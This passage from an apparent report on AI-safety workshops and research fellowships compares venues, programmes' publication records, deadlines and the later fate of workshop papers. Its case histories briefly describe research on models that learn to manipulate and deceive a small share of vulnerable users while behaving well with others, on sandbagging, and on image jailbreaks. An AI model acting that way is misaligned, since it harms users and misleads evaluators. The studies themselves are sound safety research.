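A dedicated interpretability conference would most directly address the shortage of space. A workshop gets only the poster places its host conference can spare, and it must compete for its slot each time. A separate conference could choose its own venue, set its dates years ahead and recruit a standing pool of reviewers. COLM's turnout in 2025 suggests that a specialised conference can attract an audience.

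It would do nothing about AI-written papers, and might attract more of them if acceptance there counted as a formal publication. It would also need at least as many reviewers as the workshop.

Newcomers would lose some of the workshop's advantages at a separate conference. If the conference published proceedings, a fellow with one good result would face the same choice as on BlackboxNLP's archival route. Newcomers would also have to pay for another trip, and they would meet fewer people from outside the field, because a conference would mostly attract those who already work on interpretability. At ICML, anyone with a workshop registration could attend, and in 2024 the organisers invited people of all backgrounds.

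Smaller events that don't depend on a large conference for space have started to appear. NEMI's *New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Series* (2024) describes a one-day meeting with talks and posters, and a second took place at Northeastern University in Boston (NEMI, 2025). But NEMI is for people who live and work in New England, and its first call particularly encouraged graduate students at universities there. An unaffiliated researcher elsewhere would have to find a similar event nearby or start one.

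Interpretability research is spreading across several conference workshops. In 2025, NeurIPS held CogInterp, a workshop on interpreting cognition in deep learning models, on the same day as the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop. In 2026, it has three interpretability workshops, including *Interpretability as a Science*, organised by Sridhar, Goyal and colleagues. Authors have more places to submit, and more teams share the reviewing. But newcomers have to work out which workshop suits their paper, and because NeurIPS is split between three cities, the specialists they most want to meet may be on another continent as well as in another room.

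## Fellowship and nonprofit research at the workshops

Fellowships give newcomers supervision, colleagues and computing power, which unaffiliated authors usually lack. The best documented fellowship is MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. Its main programme is full-time and lasts 10 to 12 weeks, according to MATS's *Winter 2024*. The winter 2024 cohort had 63 fellows and 20 mentors. A year later, MATS had about 80 fellows and 40 mentors.

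In a ten-week fellowship, a fellow who spends two weeks choosing a question and two writing up has six left for experiments, which may be enough for one clear result on one or two models. That is roughly what a workshop accepting four-page papers on unfinished work requires, while a main-conference reviewer would probably want more models and more baselines.

Fellows can also apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which starts about two weeks after the main programme. MATS accepted 72% of extension applicants from the winter 2024 cohort and roughly 80% from recent cohorts. Since workshop papers are non-archival, a fellow can present the first result at a workshop and spend the extension turning it into a conference paper. Doing so costs much more than producing the workshop paper alone. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists $7,680 a month for stipend and housing and $8,000 a month for compute,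 so a six-month extension costs about $94,000 if the fellow uses the whole compute allowance.

### What MATS fellows publish

MATS (2026) reported in June that over 500 researchers had been through the programme and that participants had co-written more than 200 papers. These totals don't show how many participants published, because fellows often share a paper and some write several.

MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* has better figures for the total number of fellows. It is unsigned and isn't on MATS's website, so its origin is uncertain, but its fellow counts fit the cohort sizes MATS has published. The analysts used an alumni tracker to count fellows with at least one publication. They grouped fellows by the last phase they attended, which the labels suggest was either the main programme or the extension.

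| Cohort | Published, main programme only | Published, stayed for extension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winter 2024 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Winter 2025 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |

In all four cohorts, fellows who stayed for the extension were more likely to have published. Overall, 75% of them had, compared with 59% of those who did not stay. Some of the gap must come from selection, since MATS gives extensions to fellows who have already shown promise. Publishing also takes time. Only 12 of the 87 fellows in the winter 2026 cohort had a tracked publication after about six months, so fellows cannot count on producing a workshop paper quickly.

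The analysts don't define "publication", which might include preprints. A 2025 survey of MATS alumni, hosted on the same site, comes closer to separating venues. Going by its percentages, 68 of 106 respondents had published something since MATS, and 35 had a paper at a top-tier conference. The other 33 probably include people with workshop papers, but the survey had no category for them, and some respondents may have counted a NeurIPS workshop as a top-tier conference. The analysts also say the respondents were more successful than alumni in general.

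Researchers can also publish on blogs instead of at workshops. In a 2024 survey of 72 alumni of its first four programmes, MATS found that 68% had published alignment research, most commonly as posts on the web forum LessWrong (45%).

MATS's lists of papers help fill in the missing affiliations at SoLaR. Felix Hofstätter and Teun van der Weij, who co-wrote three SoLaR papers in 2024 on sandbagging and hidden abilities, had been fellows in the winter 2024 cohort. MATS also reports that NeurIPS workshops accepted research by its summer 2024 fellows on models that manipulate users, which is almost certainly the SoLaR spotlight on that subject. Three more fellows wrote a paper with Marius Hobbhahn on estimating what agents can do, which matches another SoLaR paper. At least five of the 71 papers therefore seem to have had a current or former fellow as an author. The real number is probably higher,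 since this counts only the papers that are easy to match.

The fellowships' lists include papers even when only one author was a fellow. MATS lists RE-Bench, a test of AI agents' research engineering by the nonprofit METR, because one of its 23 authors was a fellow. It lists an interpretability paper from Apollo Research for the same reason. Fellowships therefore share many papers with nonprofits that have permanent staff, so adding their totals together would count some papers twice.

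### How other programmes report workshop papers

London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs puts its fellows in teams of three or four, and each team has 13 weeks to choose a project, write a paper and submit it. Choosing the project takes the first week, which leaves 36 to 48 person-weeks for each paper, about four times what a MATS fellow working alone has.

LASR Labs usually says whether its papers were accepted at a workshop or the main conference. It reported that NeurIPS workshops had accepted all five of its 2024 papers, and that four of its five groups in 2023 had papers at NeurIPS workshops or the ICLR conference. It later reported that NeurIPS had accepted half of the papers from its spring 2025 cohort. Elsewhere it mentions three main-conference papers at NeurIPS 2025, so the cohort probably produced six papers. Half is about twice the normal acceptance rate, but at least three of six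 average papers would be accepted about 16% of the time, so this is weak evidence that LASR papers are better than average.

Apart Research has about four full-time staff and works mostly online. People start with a weekend hackathon, and the most promising go on to a four-to-six-week "Studio" and then a fellowship of four to six months. Apart Research counted 22 peer-reviewed publications from 105 fellows by November 2025, or about one for every five fellows. That total combines workshop and conference papers, but a list of recent results separates them, with one NeurIPS main-conference paper and four NeurIPS workshop papers from Apart's teams, including a spotlight at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop. In 2023, when 10 of its 24 fellows had finished their research, Apart Research reported a combined total of three papers accepted at "workshops and conferences".

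SPAR is a part-time, remote programme in which people work with a mentor for 5 to 20 hours a week over three months. In *Research program for AI risks*, SPAR advertises that its research "has been accepted at ICML and NeurIPS", but doesn't say how many papers were accepted or in which track. SPAR says one round alone had over 90 projects, so the claim would be true even if very few of them had been accepted.

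| Programme | Format | Reported output | Workshop papers separate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATS | 10–12 weeks, full-time | 200+ papers from 500+ researchers | For some individual papers, not in the total |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks, full-time, in teams | 5 of 5 papers at NeurIPS workshops in 2024 | Usually |
| Apart Research | 4–6 months after a hackathon and Studio | 22 publications from 105 fellows | In recent results, not in the total |
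| SPAR | 3 months, part-time | Papers "accepted at ICML and NeurIPS" | No |

University institutes also include workshop papers in their publication counts, so workshops clearly aren't just a fallback for outsiders. MCML (2026), a machine-learning research centre in Munich, announced 40 papers at ICLR, 33 from the main conference and seven from workshops. Mila (2025), a large institute in Montreal, had just over 40 main-conference papers at ICML and almost 50 workshop papers.

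Acceptance counts can mislead when they don't separate workshop papers from main-conference papers. Algoverse, a research programme for students, announced five acceptances "at ICLR 2025" under a paragraph about the conference's prestige, but the first paper listed was at a workshop on trust in language models (Algoverse, 2025). That autumn it announced that 60 papers by 230 students had been accepted to NeurIPS. Most of these were probably workshop papers, since 60 main-conference papers would be about 50% more than Mila had at ICML.

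None of the four safety programmes goes that far, but SPAR's wording is ambiguous in the same way. A programme could easily write "at a NeurIPS workshop" and say how many papers its participants submitted. Without the number of submissions, readers can't tell how often fellows' papers are accepted, even from a careful list of acceptances.

### Fellowship dates and workshop deadlines

MATS's winter and summer cohorts fit the conference calendar well. The winter 2025 cohort ran from January to March, and submissions to the Actionable Interpretability Workshop at ICML closed on 19 May, so fellows had seven weeks after the cohort ended to finish a paper. But the main programme's funding would have stopped by then, so a fellow without an extension had to do that work unpaid or alongside a job.

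The MATS summer programme ran from June to August in 2026. Submission deadlines for NeurIPS workshops tend to fall around the end of the programme or soon after. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's deadline was 22 August in 2025, and SoLaR's was 14 September in 2024. A summer fellow therefore writes the paper in the last weeks of the programme, when the mentor is still available but there is less time to fix a failed experiment.

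According to MATS, its autumn 2026 cohort ran from 28 September to 4 December. It ended a week before the NeurIPS workshops opened, long after their submission deadlines, so the ICLR workshops in April are the natural next venue.

Other programmes fit less neatly.

| Programme | Research ends | A nearby workshop deadline | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPAR, spring 2026 | 16 May | Philosophy Meets Machine Learning (ICML), 11 May | Closes five days before the end |
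| LASR Labs, summer 2025 | 24 October | ResponsibleFM (NeurIPS), 3 November | Ten days to spare |
| LASR Labs, summer 2026 | 16 October | NeurIPS workshops, which had to send decisions by 29 September | Closed long before the end |

LASR Labs started its summer 2026 programme on 20 July, so a team aiming for a late-August deadline would have had about five weeks, including the week for choosing a project. In 2025, ResponsibleFM's very late deadline happened to suit LASR's teams. The NeurIPS rule on decision dates may have improved reviewing, but it also ruled out deadlines that late. LASR's next cohort finishes on 9 April 2027, about a month before ICML workshop submissions would close if the workshops keep to their 2026 dates.

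### Governance fellows

Technical AI governance is research on the tools that AI rules depend on, such as ways to check whether a company is keeping an agreement. ICML's list of workshops for 10 and 11 July 2026, published by Neu and Paquette, includes Technical AI Governance Research, which gives governance researchers their own venue at a machine-learning conference.

Governance fellowships are about as long as technical ones. MATS had at least four governance mentors by summer 2024. GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* describes a three-month programme for people at the start of their careers and for professionals new to AI governance. Governance fellows' work varies a lot, and only some of it suits a machine-learning workshop.

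One of the papers listed by MATS, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), would fit easily at these workshops because it has a method, an adversary and error rates, all of which an ICML reviewer knows how to judge. Kimpson, Baker and Graham wanted to detect large training runs without trusting the data centre's operator. A training run repeats the same steps many times, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm, and their method tracks that rhythm as it drifts. In simulations, it caught at least 96% of training runs when the operator wasn't hiding them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective way to hide a run concealed up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of those runs over a whole day. In small-scale tests, hiding this way also required roughly two to four times as much compute to train an equally good model.

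Stelling, Yang and colleagues, including MATS fellows from the winter 2025 cohort, compared a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI with what over a dozen companies had already promised to do. For most of the safety and security measures, they found relevant passages in the documents of at least five companies. The comparison is useful to a regulator, but it isn't machine learning, and its authors needed regulators to see it while the code was still a draft. Posting it straight away was better than waiting months for a workshop. SoLaR's sociotechnical track would have suited it better than most workshops.

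### Barriers for people without an institution

The first barrier is getting into a programme. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026 and about 120, or one in 18, received offers, according to the selection analysis attributed to MATS (2026). In autumn 2025, SPAR matched 13% of people who applied to one or two projects and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Applying to more projects probably helps, but people who do so may also be keener or better prepared.

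MATS seems to have more willing mentors than it can use. For winter 2025, 87 people offered to mentor and together asked for 223 fellows, nearly three times as many as MATS took. An independent board helped MATS choose among the mentors, and some presumably weren't good enough. Alumni in the 2024 survey also got less from mentors who had little time or experience.

Selection may also favour people who need the help less. In the analysis of MATS's records, a score for the applicant's existing publications was the strongest predictor of whether fellows in the two most recent cohorts would publish. The analysts recommended keeping a similar measure in future selection. This makes sense for a programme that wants productive fellows, but it puts people who have never published at a disadvantage when they apply for the help that would get them published. SPAR is more open, and many of its participants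 start with no research experience.

According to MATS, 48% of the fellows in its winter 2024 cohort were studying for a degree, so they could list a university on their papers and perhaps ask it for travel money.

Those who get in receive generous support. MATS gave its summer 2026 fellows a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for compute, along with housing, meals, travel and a research manager. LASR raised its stipend from £11,000 in summer 2026 to £15,000 for the following winter, and provides food, office space and flights. Apart has much less to spend per person. It estimates that a Studio place costs about $1,000 and a fellowship place about $5,000, and its partners provide at least as much again in free compute. Much of this money is philanthropic. Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program*, for example, records a grant of £230,010.

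Fellowships mainly support the research itself, and the conference comes later. A fellow who finishes in August and gets into a NeurIPS workshop has to attend in person in December, more than three months after the stipend ends. An extension solves this for many MATS fellows. LASR helps participants come to London through a British exchange visa scheme, but this doesn't help them attend a conference in Seoul or Rio de Janeiro. A small organisation can still arrange travel, as Apart Research did when it had between 9 and 15 researchers presenting at each of three successive conferences. Researchers outside any programme have to find the money for registration, flights and a hotel, and may also need a visa. For them, virtual posters like those at the 2026 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop may be the only realistic option.

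Academic writing is a less obvious barrier. Newcomers often don't know how much related work to cite, which baselines reviewers expect or how strongly to word a claim. LASR runs workshops on writing, and MATS has research managers who meet fellows every week. An author working alone may learn these conventions only from the reviews. One MATS alumnus called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome".

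### Do deadlines help fellows or rush them?

Programme organisers mostly believe in external targets. In a 2023 funding application, Apart Research argued that most research careers more or less require a peer-reviewed paper, and that newcomers are much less likely to get one quickly without structure and guidance. LASR tells applicants that its whole programme is built around writing and submitting a paper, and lists group accountability among its benefits.

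The 2024 MATS survey offers some support for the idea that fellowships mainly help people finish things. Of the alumni who responded, 78% said their publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without the programme, while only 8% said the programme had made its quality "much higher". One said that a workshop paper written at MATS and the skills learned there had led directly to a job. But fellows also got money, mentors and colleagues, so the survey can't show how much a deadline adds.

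Criticism of deadlines is harder to find, perhaps because the people who publish these accounts run the programmes. A few alumni raised related concerns. One complained that writing a research proposal and preparing a five-minute talk took quite a bit of time away from research. Another had about ten project ideas and planned to start with the quicker ones, but didn't want to write something up, collect some upvotes and see it forgotten, as can also happen to a rushed workshop paper.

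The best argument against hurrying may come from LASR itself, which tells applicants that two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter, and that learning to tell which are promising often takes years. Yet it gives them only a week to choose a project. Supervisors can partly make up for applicants' inexperience by proposing good projects, but a team with a paper due in week 13 still has a strong reason to choose a question it is sure of answering.

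The pressure varies by program. At MATS, 75 of the 96 tracked fellows from summer 2025 seem to have stayed for the extension, so most of them could build on a small first result. LASR has no built-in extension, but its teams can do more in the time they have. SPAR participants are in the hardest position because each has only about 60 to 250 hours for the whole project, and the spring round ends just as ICML's workshops close.

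A workshop deadline is probably good for most newcomers, because they learn less from an unfinished project and others have nothing to check. The deadline does the most harm when it determines the research question. Fellows can limit this by choosing the project first and looking for a workshop about halfway through, when the likely result is clearer.

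## What became of individual workshop papers

Of five workshop papers by nonprofit and fellowship researchers, three were later accepted at a main conference, one became a standard method without being accepted at one, and one has attracted very little attention.

### A circuit in GPT-2

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a paper at the 2022 ML Safety Workshop, became one of the best-known papers in mechanistic interpretability. It came from Redwood Research, an AI-safety nonprofit, and Jacob Steinhardt was a co-author. It examines how GPT-2 small, an early language model, predicts the indirect object in a sentence such as "After Ana and Ben had lunch, Ana gave the bill to", where the correct completion is "Ben".

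*Interpretability in the Wild* studied how a language model completes a sentence with whichever of two names has appeared only once. It traced this ability to a circuit, a small part of the network mainly responsible for one task. The circuit consists of attention heads, which move information between words. Roughly, some heads detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and a third group copies the remaining name into the answer. Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, called this perhaps the third well-understood circuit in a real model.

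*Interpretability in the Wild* changed between versions, but the workshop doesn't seem to have caused much of the change. The workshop abstract lists 28 heads, while the preprint, which Wang and colleagues posted on 1 November 2022, lists 26. The workshop's audience can't have prompted the correction, because the workshop took place on 9 December, but its reviewers might have. The abstract published at ICLR in 2023 is almost identical to the workshop one and still lists 28 heads, so Wang and colleagues had probably submitted the paper to ICLR before they posted the preprint, at least five weeks before the workshop.

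ICLR's reviewers had a clearer effect. The authors originally defined the task as completing the sentence with the right name. A reviewer pointed out that they had only measured whether the model preferred the right name to the wrong one, which it can do even when it gives both names a low probability. The authors corrected the definition. The reviewers also got them to tone down several other claims, and ICLR asked for a more critical discussion of the paper's limitations.

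Other researchers soon treated the paper as a model for how to study a circuit. The organisers of the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop cited it four times in the 2024 call on their ICML workshop page. Arthur Conmy, a co-author who had by then joined Google DeepMind, was on the workshop's panel that year. But the circuit the paper describes is missing important parts, according to a stricter test that Redwood developed later. The test scrambles everything in the network that an explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the behaviour survives.

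### Learning to manipulate users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, led by Marcus Williams of MATS and Micah Carroll of UC Berkeley, earned a SoLaR spotlight in 2024. The team trained language models on ratings from simulated users, much as a company might train a chatbot on thumbs-up clicks. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings.

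The most worrying result was that even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. An evaluator who tried such a model with 20 randomly chosen users would have a two-in-three chance of including no vulnerable user, and might conclude that the model was safe. Williams and Carroll also tested two remedies, further safety training and filtering out bad responses with another language model, which helped in some settings and backfired in others.

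"Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback", as SoLaR's programme lists it, went on to the main conference at ICLR in 2025 under a more cautious title, which names the subject without asserting the result. The change could have come from SoLaR's reviewers, the workshop audience, ICLR's reviewers or the authors themselves.

### BatchTopK, a method that stayed at a workshop

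Bart Bussmann and Patrick Leask, both MATS fellows, wrote a paper with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. It improves sparse autoencoders, small networks that describe a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers can try to work out what each feature means.

An earlier design, TopK, keeps the k most active features for every input and sets the rest to zero, so a simple input gets as many features as a complicated one. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proposes a small change, keeping the n × k largest activations across a whole batch of n inputs. The table shows an invented example with two inputs and k = 2.

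| Input | Activations | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9, 8, 7, 1 | 9, 8 | 9, 8, 7 |
| B | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 3, 2 | 3 |

Both methods keep four activations, or two per input on average, but BatchTopK gives the extra one to input A, where it matters more. The drawback is that the features kept for one input depend on the other inputs in the batch. After training, the researchers therefore switch to a fixed threshold and drop every activation below it. They set the threshold to the smallest activation kept in a batch, averaged over many batches. In the example, the smallest activation kept is 3.

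BatchTopK reconstructed the activations of two language models, GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, more accurately than TopK did. The comparison with JumpReLU, the best existing design, was closer. On Gemma, BatchTopK beat JumpReLU only at k = 16, as measured by how much the reconstruction harmed the model's predictions. Its practical advantage over JumpReLU is that users can choose the average number of features directly, without training many versions to find the right setting.

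The paper was a workshop poster, and there doesn't seem to have been a main-conference version. AI Forensics' *Mechanistic Interpretability* page, which lists Leask's projects, calls it a "NeurIPS'24 poster", which readers could easily take to mean the main conference. MATS gives the paper 48 citations in an entry dated 17 December 2025.

Researchers were still using BatchTopK in July 2026, when *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* used it for every autoencoder. It has also been used beyond language models. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applied it to a model that designs drug molecules, keeping an average of 64 out of 1,024 features per molecule. *Priors in Time* (2025) derives the statistical assumptions behind BatchTopK and other common designs.

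A short paper was probably enough because the idea takes only a few lines of code, which the authors released. Other researchers could test it on their own models, so they had little need for a main conference's approval. Leask also had a NeurIPS 2024 poster on "stitching" together autoencoders of different sizes, which seems to have grown into a paper at ICLR's main conference in 2025. Stitching was a way to investigate whether autoencoders find the basic units of a model's computation, which is a larger question, so there was more left to do.

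### Two papers with less impact

Dan Valentine and James Chua were the MATS fellows among the 15 authors of another SoLaR spotlight from 2024. The team tested over 40 models that accept both images and text, looking for altered pictures that would jailbreak many of them at once. A picture that worked on one model rarely worked on another unless the two were closely related. This negative result is useful because written jailbreaks often do transfer between models. ICLR published the paper at its 2025 main conference, and MATS lists 20 citations for it as of December 2025.

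The SoLaR paper on estimating what AI agents can do had only four citations on the same list. Three MATS fellows, Axel Højmark, Govind Pimpale and Arjun Panickssery, wrote it with Jérémy Scheurer and Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research. They examined two methods for estimating how often an agent would complete a task it almost never completes in testing.

One method divides the task into subtasks and multiplies their success rates. If an agent passes each of three subtasks half the time, the estimate for the whole task is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. The true rate is higher if the agent can sometimes finish without passing all three. The other method lets a human expert guide the agent and then adjusts the result for the help. Højmark and colleagues found that the subtask method underestimated the success rate on many realistic tasks, and that the expert method's estimates were even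 further off on every task they tried.

An evaluator who relied on either method could therefore underestimate how common a dangerous ability was. That matters a lot to the few teams that use these methods but little to anyone else, which may be why the paper has so few citations. It doesn't seem to have had a main-conference version.

### Why famous papers are a poor guide

The 2022 ML Safety Workshop and the 2024 editions of SoLaR and the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop together accepted more than 260 papers. If only 2% of them became widely used, that would still be about five papers, enough to provide the examples on a fellowship's website or in a section like this one. A few famous papers are therefore little evidence of how a typical workshop paper does.

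Citation counts for a less selective group are more informative. The first 14 papers on MATS's page for its summer 2024 cohort had between 0 and 69 citations in December 2025, with a median of 10. The top three, including BatchTopK, had 64% of the citations. These are fellows' papers in general, and some may never have been at a workshop. But they came out at around the same time and from the same programme, so age and the fellows' circumstances can't explain most of the spread.

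The spread also makes the mean misleading. For these 14 papers it is 19, nearly twice the median, and only five papers reached it. A fellow deciding whether to write a workshop paper can expect a result closer to the agent-evaluation paper's than to BatchTopK's.

### How often do workshop papers lead to later ones?

Nobody seems to have published a study of what became of safety workshop papers. The closest study is from human–computer interaction. In *Tracking the follow-up of work in progress papers*, Mubin, Arsalan and Al Mahmud (2017) traced 546 short papers from the 2010 and 2011 editions of the CHI and HRI conferences. Authors presented these papers as posters, in tracks meant to provide feedback on unfinished research. CHI accepted about 40% of submissions to its track, roughly twice the rate for full papers.

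In 2017, Mubin and colleagues took 546 short papers and searched Google Scholar for later papers that cited each one and shared at least one author with it. They found none for 243 of the short papers (45%). They then read the later papers for a sample of the rest and judged that only 46% of the citations came from real extensions of the original work. Most of the others mentioned it only as background.

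Some authors extend a paper without citing it, so this method misses some follow-ups. Mubin and colleagues took 75 papers with no self-citations, checked the authors' publication records, and found likely extensions of 21. If the same proportion holds for the other papers without self-citations, at most about two-thirds of the short papers had any follow-up. The true share is probably much lower, because many of the self-citations weren't extensions.

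Progress to the main conference was much rarer. The 384 CHI papers received only 35 self-citations from later full papers at CHI, so at most 9% of them led to a full paper there. Others led to papers elsewhere, and another 34 self-citations came from later work-in-progress papers at CHI. Mubin and colleagues suggest that many of the abandoned projects were student work that ended with a course or degree. Projects could also be abandoned when a fellowship ends.

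Judging by self-citations, the short papers were continued about as often as full papers. In an earlier study of computer-science papers, which Mubin and colleagues used for comparison, 44% of full conference papers had no self-citations. A lack of follow-up doesn't necessarily mean that a workshop failed, since researchers abandon or complete lines of work at every stage.

I expect safety workshop papers to be published at main conferences at a higher rate, because many of these workshops accept papers already under review at a conference. The five papers that won prizes or honourable mentions at the 2024 ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop are a small test of this. The table counts a paper as published if a main conference later accepted it under the same title.

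| Award | Paper | Main conference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First prize | The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models | ICLR 2025 |
| Second prize | InversionView | NeurIPS 2024 |
| Third prize | Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs | NeurIPS 2024 |
| Honourable mention | Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects | None known |
| Honourable mention | Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models | NeurIPS 2024 |

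Four out of five is a high rate, but it can't be extended to the other 88 accepted papers, which the judges thought were weaker. The three NeurIPS 2024 papers were due at the main conference on 22 May, a month before the workshop sent its decisions on 23 June. Comments from the workshop could have improved the replies to NeurIPS reviewers or the final versions, but the research was already complete enough to submit.

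### Feedback, selection and papers that were good anyway

When a workshop paper later succeeds, comments from reviewers and visitors may have improved it. The reviewers may instead have been good at picking strong papers, or the paper might have done just as well without the workshop. The difference matters to a newcomer because only feedback improves the research itself.

The five histories above offer weak evidence that workshop feedback improves papers. The best-documented improvements, to the GPT-2 paper, came from ICLR's reviewers, which isn't surprising because workshop review is much lighter. However, useful conversations at a poster rarely leave a public record, so the histories probably understate how much those conversations helped.

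Better evidence on the effect of presenting a paper comes from the American Political Science Association's 2012 annual meeting, which was cancelled because of Hurricane Isaac after the programme had been decided. In *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, de Leon and McQuillin (2020) compared papers due to be presented there with papers from meetings that went ahead. In a dataset of 29,142 papers, presenting a paper raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points. Organisers had selected both groups, so selection can't explain the difference.

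If the same effect applied to the 93 papers at the 2024 interpretability workshop, about five would have been cited that otherwise wouldn't have been. This benefit is modest, and it includes publicity as well as feedback. De Leon and McQuillin attribute it partly to face-to-face meetings. The effect could be smaller in machine learning, where most researchers post preprints that others can find without attending an event, but larger for an unknown author, whose preprint few people would otherwise notice.

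Selection is harder to test because most workshops keep rejected papers private. The NeurIPS conference has better records. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) includes a search for the 1,264 papers that the conference rejected in 2014. The search found 680, of which 427 had appeared at other venues, including 33 at ICML and 15 at a later NeurIPS. Some rejected papers had hundreds or thousands of citations.

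At least a third of the rejected papers were published elsewhere, and a few became very influential. If authors can recover from a main-conference rejection this often, a strong paper probably doesn't need a workshop acceptance to succeed. Some of the later successes could be due to reviewers' comments, though, since authors may have revised their papers between submissions.

I think the last explanation accounts for most of the later success of papers that were already under review at a main conference. BatchTopK probably also succeeded more because of its released code than because of its poster. The workshop is likely to matter most to people with unfinished work who don't already have a mentor like Nanda or Steinhardt, and none of the well-known examples came from people in that position.

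The 2026 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop could provide much better evidence because it had both in-person and virtual posters. After two years, the chairs could compare the citations and later venues of papers just above and just below the cutoff for an in-person place. Those papers should be about equally good, so any large difference would probably come from presenting in person. Comparing the weakest accepted papers with the best rejected ones would similarly show the effect of acceptance itself. The chairs would have to keep the scores and track the rejected papers, but they could publish the totals without naming anyone.

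## Whether workshop papers count for academic credibility

A workshop paper adds the most credibility with people who will read the research, such as a possible PhD supervisor or an AI safety employer, and the least in evaluations that count papers by venue, such as university rankings and some promotion reviews. Few of these audiences have published a rule on non-archival workshop papers, so part of this section is inferred from how they treat publications in general.

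### Doctoral admissions

Applicants don't need a publication to get into a machine-learning PhD programme, but having one helps, according to Sutton (2020) in *How do you break into a career in machine learning?*. Sutton was advising someone who felt shut out of top research centres for lack of experience at a similar place, and added that the higher up the rankings applicants aim, the more they need any help they can get. Sutton didn't distinguish workshop papers from main-conference papers, but on this reasoning a workshop paper is worth having.

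The timing also favours workshops. Most US programmes take applications in December. A fellow who finished a project in August 2026 and sent it to a NeurIPS workshop should have had a decision by 29 September, while a paper submitted to ICLR's main conference that autumn would normally still be under review in December.

Academics who read applications know the difference between workshop papers and main-conference papers, and a Stanford computer-science course teaches it to students. The course's slides group workshops with posters, demos and preprints as non-archival places to get feedback and exposure. They also suggest that students use a Stanford travel grant of up to $1,500 to present their work at such a venue.

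Some advice for applicants to the top deep-learning programmes assumes that they already have at least one publication. At those programmes, a single workshop paper may only bring an applicant up to the usual standard. A letter from the mentor probably adds more, because the mentor can explain what the applicant did on a paper with five authors.

### University hiring and promotion

Workshop papers add little to academic credibility. Universities routinely rate journal papers above conference papers, and conference papers above those from small workshops. Computer science is unusual in giving its selective conferences so much weight, and a committee that assesses candidates from several disciplines may exclude conference papers altogether. A candidate may have to explain to such a committee why an ICML paper matters, and is unlikely to persuade it that a workshop paper does.

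Some departments publish lists of venues. Washington State University's *CS Publication Venues* covers journals and conferences, with an asterisk beside each conference that the website CSRankings counts. AAAI has an asterisk, but SafeAI workshop papers aren't AAAI papers, even though they were presented at the AAAI conference.

However, the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments, advised in 2015 that universities should judge candidates on a few of their best publications instead of counting them all. A candidate could then put forward a workshop paper that many other researchers had used. This would only make sense for a paper like BatchTopK, and most candidates for academic jobs will have a main-conference paper that is easier to justify choosing.

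### Rankings and citation databases

CSRankings compares computer-science departments by what their faculty publish. According to its *FAQ*, it counts only papers of at least six pages at the top conferences in each area. It has no separate rule for workshops, but these conditions seem to exclude them, since a four-page workshop paper is too short and even a nine-page one isn't a main-conference paper.

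Each author of a paper with n authors gets 1/n of the credit. Only full-time, tenure-track faculty who can supervise computer-science PhD students earn credit for their department. If a professor and three fellows publish a paper at ICML, the professor's department gets 0.25 and the fellows' nonprofit gets nothing. For a department with credit c₁ to c_k in k areas, the overall score is:

average count = [(c₁ + 1) × (c₂ + 1) × … × (c_k + 1)]^(1/k)

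A department with 15 credits in machine learning and 3 in one other area scores √(16 × 4) = 8. The ICML paper raises the score to about 8.06, while the same paper at a workshop would not change it. A professor who cares about the ranking therefore has a slight reason to prefer the main conference, but most workshops are non-archival, so the fellows can usually present the paper at a workshop and also publish it at the main conference.

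The bibliography dblp lists peer-reviewed workshop papers together with conference papers, because in computer science it is "hard (or even impossible) to draw the line" between them. However, it usually classes work as informal if the authors may still publish it in a peer-reviewed journal or proceedings, as is the case with non-archival workshop papers.

QS, which ranks whole universities, uses labels in the citation database Scopus to decide which papers count. According to its *Paper Definitions*, QS counts anything Scopus labels a conference paper but excludes editorials and short surveys.

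| | Non-archival workshop paper | Archival workshop paper | Main-conference paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dblp | Informal, if listed | Same category as conference papers | Conference paper |
| CSRankings | Not counted | Apparently not counted | Counted at listed conferences, from six pages |
| QS | Not counted without a suitable Scopus entry | Counted if Scopus labels it a conference paper | Counted if Scopus labels it a conference paper |

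A SafeAI paper in the proceedings can therefore look more like a formal publication than a SoLaR spotlight does. The databases record how the organisers published the paper, which is a poor guide to how strictly reviewers assessed it.

### AI safety employers and funders

Employers in AI safety can often judge the work directly, since the people hiring tend to know the subject. On its careers page, Anthropic has encouraged applicants to put independent research, an insightful blog post or substantial open-source work at the top of their CVs. Research with good code would fit that description whether or not a workshop had accepted it.

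The acceptance may matter more earlier, when someone has to cut hundreds of applications to a shortlist. If MATS keeps scoring applicants' existing publications, a workshop paper could help, depending on how much weight the scorers give to the venue. At least one MATS alumnus got a job partly through a workshop paper.

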